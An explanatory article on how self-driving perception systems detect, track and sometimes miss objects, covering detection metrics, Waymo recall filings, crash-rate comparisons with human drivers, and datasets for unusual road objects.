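# Obvious mistakes by self-driving perception systems, and what testing on diverse road data can reveal

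## The question and the parts of a perception system

A self-driving car's perception system consists of sensors and the software that interprets their raw measurements. It produces a continuously updated description of what is on the road, where it is and how it is moving, which other software uses to choose a path and a speed. If a pedestrian is missing from the description, the car will not brake for her. Most perception software now consists largely of neural networks, models that engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming rule by rule. These networks sometimes fail on things that any driver would notice.

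Fisher Yu (2018) announced a dataset of 100,000 driving videos from the University of California, Berkeley, in *BDD100K*. He wrote that "recent events" showed it was not yet clear how a man-made perception system could avoid "even seemingly obvious mistakes" in the real world. He didn't name the events, but he was probably thinking of an Uber test car that had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, about ten weeks earlier.

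To design and test better software, he wanted a large, diverse set of recordings from real streets, in the form of video, which shows what came before and after each frame. He called diversity especially important for testing robustness and gave little argument for the other properties. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), by engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, supplies some of the missing argument. The engineers point out that a detector may do worse on kinds of object that rarely appear in its data, which is a reason to want a lot of data. They also prefer varied recordings from real roads to test-track or synthetic material, because nobody can specify every small detail of a street in advance, and real recordings include details nobody thought to specify. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the research paper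 on the same dataset, contrasts its videos with an earlier collection of isolated images, which don't show how a scene changes.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, and a pedestrian is walking towards its lane 28 metres ahead. The car will reach her in two seconds.

A perception system starts with raw measurements. A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels many times a second, and a person in view fills a few thousand of them. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, some of them on the person's coat. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast a surface is approaching or receding. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes using lidar for geometry, cameras for street signs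 and traffic-light colours, and radar for velocity. Radar also works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the hardware cost of a Waymo at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla, which partly explains why the two companies disagree about sensors.

The next part is the detector, the model that finds and names objects in one camera image or one laser scan. Given an image, it outputs a list in which each entry has a box around part of the image, a class name such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software then discards every entry below a fixed confidence threshold. If our pedestrian gets 0.60, she stays on the list when the threshold is 0.5 but is removed when it is 0.8.

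Sensor fusion then combines the sensors' measurements. The camera's box provides the object's name, the lidar points inside it the distance in metres, and the radar echo the speed. Some designs fuse the data earlier. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single network that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time before outputting objects. Waymo tuned this module for speed. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter. Fusion also partly protects against a bad detector, since a second sensor may pick up an object that one network has missed.

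So far the system has detected a pedestrian and located her. The tracker then estimates her motion by matching the latest detections to earlier ones of the same object. If one scan puts her 2.94 metres from the car's path and the next, a tenth of a second later, puts her at 2.80 metres, linking the two gives a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second towards the lane. In practice, one pair of scans is too noisy, so trackers smooth over many. The tracker outputs a single object with a lasting identity, a position and a velocity.

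The prediction module uses these tracked objects, usually with a map, to estimate where each will be over the next several seconds. At 1.4 metres a second, she will reach the car's path in two seconds, at the same moment as the car. The planner uses the scene and the predictions to choose a path and a speed, in this case by braking, and a control layer turns that plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Meanwhile, another module works out the car's own position, often by matching sensor data to a detailed stored map.

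### Systems that merge the steps

Separate modules are practical because engineers can debug or replace one without touching the others, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the alternatives, argue that the interfaces between modules are brittle. Engineers may tune a perception module to a detection score that is only weakly related to good driving, and the planner works from a summary that omits part of what the sensors measured.

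In response, engineers built end-to-end systems, in which they train the whole chain together on the quality of the final driving, so that training can use an error in the path to correct how the network handles pixels. In the narrowest sense of the term, an end-to-end system turns camera images into steering commands with nothing readable in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, from 2024, as a single network that replaced everything from camera input to the car's controls. But Guan and colleagues stress that many systems now called end-to-end keep intermediate structure. UniAD, an influential research system, still performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, and its designers trained these stages to serve the final plan.

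Waymo takes a middle approach. Its perception network passes both objects and learned numerical features to a second network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are moving further towards pure end-to-end networks, while Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo's blog post on the subject contains no test results for the designs it rejected, so outsiders cannot verify that claim.

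Mistakes are easier to investigate when a perception system produces intermediate results that engineers can inspect. If the system keeps a list of objects, an engineer can check whether a pedestrian was on it. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no such list, so the same failure is much harder to locate.

### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can miss a real object (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive). To count these errors, testers compare the detector's boxes with reference boxes drawn around the real objects. A detection usually counts as correct, as in *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021), if its confidence is above a threshold, its class is right, and its box overlaps the reference box by enough.

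Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box around a pedestrian is 40 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box counts as a correct detection if the tester requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but as both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian if the tester requires 0.75.

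Two scores follow from the counts:

- Precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false alarms). It is the share of reported objects that are real.
- Detection rate = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + missed objects). It is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Papers call it recall.

Suppose a small test contains five pedestrians, and the detector produces six boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The box at 0.75 is on a poster and the one at 0.40 is on a shadow. The other four are on real pedestrians, and the fifth pedestrian gets no box at any confidence.

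| Confidence threshold | Correct detections | False alarms | Missed pedestrians | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more pedestrians, and it misses the fifth pedestrian at every setting. A low threshold is also unsafe, because a car that brakes hard for posters risks being hit from behind.

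Average precision (AP), the standard detector score, summarises performance across all thresholds. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) defines it as the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. In the small test, four pedestrians are detected as the threshold falls, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, and the one who is never detected counts as zero. AP is the average of these five numbers, 0.68. Many papers then average AP over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and over all object classes, as *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes.

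That paper also warns that most neural detectors have poorly calibrated confidence. A detector may not be right 60% of the time when its score is 0.60, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing. AP is of limited help in choosing one because it covers every threshold, while a car runs with the one its engineers have set.

### What counts as an obvious mistake

None of these scores separates excusable errors from obvious ones. From here on, an obvious mistake means an error that an attentive human driver with the same view would almost never make.

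Regulators also compare automated driving with human driving, but they judge driving as a whole. The United Nations rules of June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones, gives the wording as "competent and careful". A system could meet that standard while still making obvious mistakes. Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Even if that figure is right, one of its cars can still drive into a flooded road that a person would have avoided.

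The words "with the same view" exclude some serious accidents. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Federal investigators are examining the case. If Waymo's account is correct, perception made no obvious mistake, because a human driver could not have seen the child any earlier. A careful driver might have passed the SUV at less than 17 mph so close to a school, but the planner, not the perception system, chooses the car's speed.

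An obvious mistake can arise in four places:

1. No sensor registers the object, for example because low sun has washed out the camera image.
2. A sensor registers the object, but the detector reports nothing.
3. The detector reports the object under the wrong name, or the tracker loses it or gives it the wrong motion.
4. The description of the scene is correct, but the prediction or the planner misunderstands or mishandles it.

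The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Abrecht and colleagues draw on ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards in systems where no part has broken. The standard describes a sequence in which a road condition triggers a weakness in the network, the network's output is wrong, and the car may then behave dangerously. In their example, a specially designed patch placed in the scene causes the detector to miss a stop sign, and the car may fail to stop. A sign of an unfamiliar design could cause the same error but would need a different remedy. An error can also be harmless. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another one that also requires a stop, the car still stops.

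Real cases do not always fit neatly into one place. In spring 2026 Waymo filed a safety recall, a formal notice of a defect and its correction, with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water", according to wording quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The slowing suggests that the system had registered something and then handled it badly, which would be the fourth place, but the notice is not enough to confirm this. A recall in November 2026 is even harder to classify. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had been following a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic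 control*. The sensors could not register the officer at that moment, and a human driver could not have seen the officer either but would have remembered that the officer was there.

### Supervised and driverless cars

What happens after a mistake depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA describes Level 2 as driver assistance, in which the system controls both speed and steering but the driver must stay fully engaged. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed them.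 At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when prompted. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

A level describes the feature in use, and one car may have features at several levels. It also describes who is meant to watch the road, so under SAE's definitions a driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and then pay less attention to traffic.

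Tesla has both supervised and driverless systems. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a customer's car to a destination, but the customer has to watch the road and remains responsible. Its Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). UA.News reported in *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* that Tesla has said it may allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones.

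In a supervised car, an alert driver can take the wheel before the car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, but then nobody can be sure what the car would have done on its own. Waymo argues that people may handle unusual situations without noticing, so driverless miles expose problems that supervised miles hide. Waymo has a commercial interest in making this argument, since Tesla is building up from driver assistance, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

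A driverless car has nobody on board to step in. Its operator may provide remote assistance, in which staff guide the car without steering it. This helps when the software flags a scene as confusing, but does little for a pedestrian the detector has missed, because the software doesn't request help with an object it hasn't detected.

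## What deployed vehicles have got wrong, and how often

Much of what outsiders know about robotaxi mistakes comes from safety recall filings. NHTSA publishes these forms, which describe the defect, its correction, the number of vehicles recalled and the events that led to the recall. Three of Waymo's filings concern poles, gates and flood water, which an attentive driver would normally notice and avoid.

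### Poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo on its way to a passenger in Phoenix, Arizona, pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The car was doing 8 mph, and the alley's poles stood level with the road instead of up on a kerb, according to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision required four conditions at once:

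1. The pole stood inside the road's boundaries, and Waymo's map had no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs some such estimate so that it doesn't stop for every small branch. On that reading, the sensors had detected the pole, and the error was to treat it as harmless. The map should have provided a backup, but it lacked the edge. The fourth condition may help explain why Waymo had not found the flaw earlier. If a dustbin had stood beside the pole, the car would have steered around the bin and so avoided the pole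 too.

Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and by 6 June all 672 of its driverless cars had the changes.

Waymo took longer to fix its cars' collisions with gates. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation and asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo later told the regulator about nine more, the last of them on 11 December 2024. None of the sixteen collisions injured anyone. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when the investigation began. An update of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and it reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last collision happened between those dates, and Waymo doesn't say which software version the car was running. The company filed the safety recall, covering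 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025, months after the repair.

Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded to the detection. A missed detection is plausible for a chain, which is so thin that few laser pulses would hit it, but less plausible for a closed gate. Without a breakdown of the sixteen collisions, nobody outside the company can tell how many of these barriers the cars failed to detect.

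### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", which rules out a simple failure to detect the water.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The planner may have applied a response that suits puddles, for which slowing down is correct. Or the perception system may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface, and the planner may have responded correctly to that estimate. The word "potentially" is consistent with both explanations. Waymo limits the defect to faster roads, which somewhat suggests a planner fault, since stopping on a fast road risks a collision from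 behind. Human drivers misjudge flood water too, so this is a less clear example of an obvious mistake than hitting a pole.

The same day, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It applied these restrictions to all 3,791 vehicles in the safety recall, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the form in May. Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service. Transport Topics reported that the cars returned to driving there before they carried customers again.

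### Documented mistakes by place of failure

In Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, two outside experts offered explanations for other failures, though these are only informed guesses. In 2024, a Tesla drove through a deer without braking. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested that a small grey animal against grey tarmac gave the detector few features to work with. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco blamed the lack of a camera under the car. A human driver might not have avoided the first impact, but would probably have known that somebody was under the car.

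The table also includes rows from three other Waymo filings with NHTSA. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers a towed truck, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers school buses, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. For autumn 2026, the table relies on journalism, namely Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The AutoSpies article is a weaker source than the filings it summarises. The two articles may describe some of the same incidents.

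The table does not include a Santa Monica crash in which a Waymo struck a child, because Waymo says a person could not have seen the child any sooner.

| Where the failure lay | Date | Vehicle | What happened | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (probable) | 2023–24 | Tesla, supervised | Crashed in glare, fog or dust with Full Self-Driving on | NHTSA investigation |
| Sensors (Riggs's view) | October 2023 | Cruise robotaxi | Dragged a pedestrian beneath the car | Popular Science |
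| Detector (Mitra's view) | 2024 | Tesla, supervised | Drove through a deer without braking | Popular Science |
| Naming or tracking | March 2018 | Uber test car | Kept changing its classification of a pedestrian with a bicycle, and killed her | Federal crash investigation |
| Naming or tracking | May 2024 | Waymo | Hit a pole that it had rated as low-damage; the map also lacked an edge | NHTSA |
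| Prediction or planning | March 2023 | Cruise robotaxi | Misjudged the movement of an articulated bus and hit its rear | Cruise's safety recall |
| Prediction or planning | December 2023 | Waymo (two cars) | Mispredicted the motion of the same towed truck and hit it | NHTSA |
| Prediction or planning (probable) | September 2025 | Waymo | Slowed for a school bus, then drove on too early | NHTSA |
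| Prediction or planning (probable) | April 2026 | Waymo | Slowed for flood water, then drove in | NHTSA |
| Prediction or planning (probable) | Autumn 2026 | Waymo | Tried to pass police who were slowing all lanes of a freeway | Hogan |
| Record does not allow sorting | December 2022 to December 2024 | Waymo | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times | NHTSA |
| Record does not allow sorting | April and May 2026 | Waymo | Entered freeway construction zones 13 times | NHTSA |
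| Record does not allow sorting | May 2026 | Waymo | Moved off and crashed after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | AutoSpies |
| Record does not allow sorting | October and November 2026 | Waymo | Closed freeway lanes: 11 incidents | AutoSpies |

Waymo accounts for nine of the fourteen rows, partly because it runs a large driverless fleet and has filed detailed forms. In most of the Waymo cases that could be sorted, the car had detected something and then misjudged it. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, drew a similar distinction in Tech Brew. He thinks current vision software copes fairly well with strange objects, such as a person carrying a disco ball, but situations that require reasoning about human behaviour are harder.

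The table is consistent with that view but is only weak evidence for it, because a case gets into the public record only when somebody notices it. A detector may miss a pedestrian for half a second and then detect her without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

No public figure shows how often these mistakes happen per mile. The nearest available figures count crashes, whatever their cause. Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

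| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It weights the human crash rates towards the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

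Waymo also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, removing the correction would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage.

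The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the results for single cities. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how Waymo estimates human driving there.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its rates with an exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events. The uncertainty is greatest for serious injuries. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies about 3 crashes where about 58 were expected. For a count of three, the method gives an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. For all reported injuries, Waymo had about 182 crashes against 1,023 expected, and the same calculation gives a much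 narrower range of about 79% to 85%. Both ranges assume that the benchmark is exact.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their most recent paper there covers 56.7 million miles, and its main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

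The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

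IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. But the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The IIHS analysis is not wholly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data.

Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage in the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested part of this objection with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain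 Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. Old cars therefore explain little of the gap, but distracted and drunk drivers may explain much of it, since they drive new cars too.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also points out that robotaxis often travel empty between rides, so there are fewer people on board to injure. That is a fair objection to the total, but it can't explain why Waymo had 7 crashes with pedestrian injuries when the benchmark predicts 93. Clubic adds that Waymo has not yet driven enough to assess deaths separately from serious injuries.

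These results don't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Waymo had a lower rate than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise had a significantly higher one.

### Few injuries and repeated mistakes

A fleet can have a low injury rate and still make the same obvious mistake many times. The sixteen collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, so they add nothing to Waymo's injury rate. Suppose a flaw causes one strange event per million miles, and one such event in a hundred injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the flaw would cause 271 events, but they would account for only 0.01 of an injury rate of 0.67 per million miles. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate safety dashboards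 can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

Human crashes also tend to have other causes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, points to impairment, drowsiness and lapses of attention, none of which affects software. The gap between robotaxis and human drivers is clearest in single-vehicle crashes, which include robotaxi mistakes such as hitting a pole or a gate. Waymo counts two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, against 72 for human drivers over the same distance. Speed is probably much of the reason, since Waymo's car hit the pole at 8 mph and a drunk driver may leave the road at 60.

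Mistakes also repeat because all the cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads a scene, the next probably will too. Human drivers have far fewer blind spots in common. Two Waymos hit the same towed truck within minutes of each other, and on 18 May 2026 seven drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The construction zones also show what a low average injury rate can miss. An error at freeway speed near road workers could do far more harm than scraping a pole, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Analysts also caution that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A low injury rate on familiar streets is good evidence of safety there, but weaker evidence of safety on a new kind of road or with the next version of the software.

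### What the public records omit

A perception system's error rate is the number of objects it got wrong divided by the number it encountered. The public knows of sixteen collisions with gates and chains, but not how many gates Waymo's cars stopped for. Counting collisions would also miss some errors, because a car can fail to detect a gate that isn't in its way.

Crash reports leave out perception errors that don't lead to a crash, such as when a car fails to detect a cyclist but happens to pass her safely, or when a supervising driver brakes in time. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in all companies' reported driverless crashes with the mix for human drivers, but this method doesn't produce crash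 rates.

The reports also include many crashes that have little to do with safety. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation engaged, and only 22% were likely to have been serious enough for a person to report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. A 2025 amendment brought the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for human drivers. That makes comparisons easier, but it may exclude some of the low-speed bumps that are early signs of a perception flaw.

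Companies that test in California with a safety driver have had to report disengagements, which are the times the driver took over or the system gave up control, together with the miles driven. Dividing disengagements by miles doesn't give a reliable error rate for perception, because a nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and many takeovers have nothing to do with perception. If the software misses an object and neither the car nor the driver reacts, there is no disengagement to count. A robotaxi in commercial service has no safety driver, so these reports can't measure its mistakes.

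Safety recall filings give the most detail about how a mistake happened, but they exist only for flaws that a company or NHTSA has judged serious enough to recall. Each filing gives the number of vehicles that ran the defective software, not the number that made the mistake, which was one in the flood filing. Waymo's filings covered 444 vehicles in February 2024, 672 that June, 1,212 in May 2025 and 3,791 in May 2026, because its fleet grew. On the forms for the towed truck, the pole, the gates, the flood and the construction zones, the field for the cause is either blank or marked as not reported.

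## Missing or misreading what is in plain view

Most detectors report an object only if they can match it to a class on a list that engineers fixed before training, so unlike a person, they can't tell that something is blocking the road without first recognising what it is. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of unusual road scenes, gives the examples of a runaway tyre and an overturned truck, which a state-of-the-art detector may miss even when they are straight ahead.

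### Why a detector overlooks a large object

For each part of an image, a typical detector calculates a score for every class on its list and another for "background", which covers everything else. If the list has no class for dogs, a dog counts as background. The training images contain unlabeled dogs, mattresses and fallen branches, and whenever the network detects one, the training procedure treats the detection as a false alarm and adjusts the network to make such detections less likely. Recording more streets doesn't help unless somebody also labels the new objects. BDD100K, the dataset that Yu announced, has only ten classes in its detection labels, none of them an animal.

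A detector can also miss an object from a class it was trained to detect. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 trucks, ten of them lying on their sides. A network that misses only those ten still finds 99.99% of the trucks, so the error barely affects the training loss. Li and colleagues found that detectors often fail on unusual examples of familiar classes.

Networks also learn to recognise objects partly by their surroundings. Trucks in training images nearly always stand on their wheels with a dark shadow underneath, so a network may rely on the wheels and shadow as much as on the rest of the truck. Low contrast makes recognition harder still by leaving few visible edges, as with a white trailer against a bright sky or the grey deer on grey tarmac that a Tesla drove through in 2024.

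Finally, the network may give the object a score below the confidence threshold. Engineers have a strong reason to set the threshold high, which is to limit false alarms. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 images would mean one roughly every three hours of driving. Few customers would put up with a car that braked hard each time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real objects the system missed.

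### An overturned truck, step by step

A car travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Half a second for processing and brake response adds 15 metres. If a white truck lies on its side across the lane with its roof towards the car, the system must recognise it from at least 90 metres away for the car to stop in time.

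1. The camera records a pale rectangle with no visible wheels, windscreen or rear lights.
2. The detector gives the rectangle a score of 0.25 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bus". The threshold is 0.5, so the software discards both.
3. Lidar, if the car has it, measures a wall of points about 2.5 metres high. A lidar detector trained on the same class list may fail to name it, although the shape alone shows that something solid is in the lane.
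4. Radar, if the car has it, receives a strong echo from something that is not moving. Many driver-assistance systems ignore stationary echoes, because bridges, signs and manhole covers produce them all the time.
5. The tracker usually waits for several detections in a row before it reports an object, so a single lucky detection changes nothing.
6. The planner receives a description of an empty lane and keeps the car at 30 metres a second.

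As the car gets closer, the truck fills more of the image and its score will probably rise. If the score reaches 0.5 when the truck is 60 metres away, the car travels 15 metres before the brakes act and has 45 metres left. It hits the truck at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 45) ≈ 19 metres a second, or about 68 km/h. A person would probably have noticed the truck from several hundred metres away.

One fix is to brake for anything solid in the lane, even if the detector can't identify it. This works best with lidar, which measures shape directly, though engineers have also trained camera networks to estimate which parts of the space ahead are occupied. Software that brakes for everything it can't identify will also brake for exhaust fumes, spray and drifting plastic bags, so the system still has to classify what it detects at some point.

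### Tests on unusual objects

CODA was an early attempt to measure the problem on real roads. It contains 1,500 scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. An object qualified if it blocked, or was about to block, the car's possible path and was either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one. More than 90% of the objects were outside the common classes. Bad visibility explains little of the difficulty, since three-quarters of the scenes have clear weather and 91% are in daylight.

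Li and colleagues tested standard detectors trained on large driving datasets, including BDD100K and Waymo's. None scored above 12.8% for average recall, which is the share of objects detected, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how much the predicted boxes must overlap the labelled ones.

This doesn't mean that a car would miss seven out of eight strange objects, because CODA deliberately concentrates on hard cases. For its largest part, the researchers started with a million scenes, used a good detector to filter out objects it already recognised as common ones, and kept 1,057 scenes, about 0.1%. The score also penalises badly drawn boxes, though a badly drawn box around a dog might still make a car brake. Despite the name "corner case", most of the objects are traffic facilities such as cones and barriers, which a car will meet at any roadworks.

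The researchers also tried an open-world detector, which can label an object "unknown". It did somewhat better than the standard detectors but still couldn't find the unfamiliar objects reliably. Two anomaly-detection methods didn't solve the problem either, and no method was clearly best.

Open-vocabulary detectors search for objects described in words instead of relying on the fixed list. Their networks learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, until a picture of a dog and the word "dog" produce similar sets of numbers. An engineer can then type "mattress" to search for mattresses without anyone having drawn boxes around them. Li and colleagues used CLIP, a well-known network of this kind, to suggest labels for CODA. People then corrected the labels, and two others checked each annotator's work.

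An open vocabulary removes the fixed list, but someone still has to choose the words to search for, engineers still have to set a threshold, and a white trailer still has few edges against a bright sky. Vision-language models, which can describe a whole scene in sentences, don't need the words in advance. However, they generally take longer to run than a small detector, and the car in the example travels three metres every tenth of a second. They are therefore easier to use as a slower second check than as the main detector.

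### Recognising that an object is unfamiliar

A car could respond cautiously to a strange object if its software at least recognised that the object was strange. Recognising this is one form of run-time self-monitoring, in which software checks how reliable its own perception is while the car is driving. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) provide a lidar dataset for testing this ability. They believe it is the first public dataset to label road anomalies point by point in three dimensions.

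STU has 70 test and validation recordings containing unfamiliar objects, and two training recordings without any. They were made with eight synchronised cameras and a 128-beam lidar. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, the researchers placed some of the objects in a controlled area and drove past them slowly. They came across others, such as a bucket, during normal driving on public roads. Including these found objects makes the test more realistic, and the placed ones add variety.

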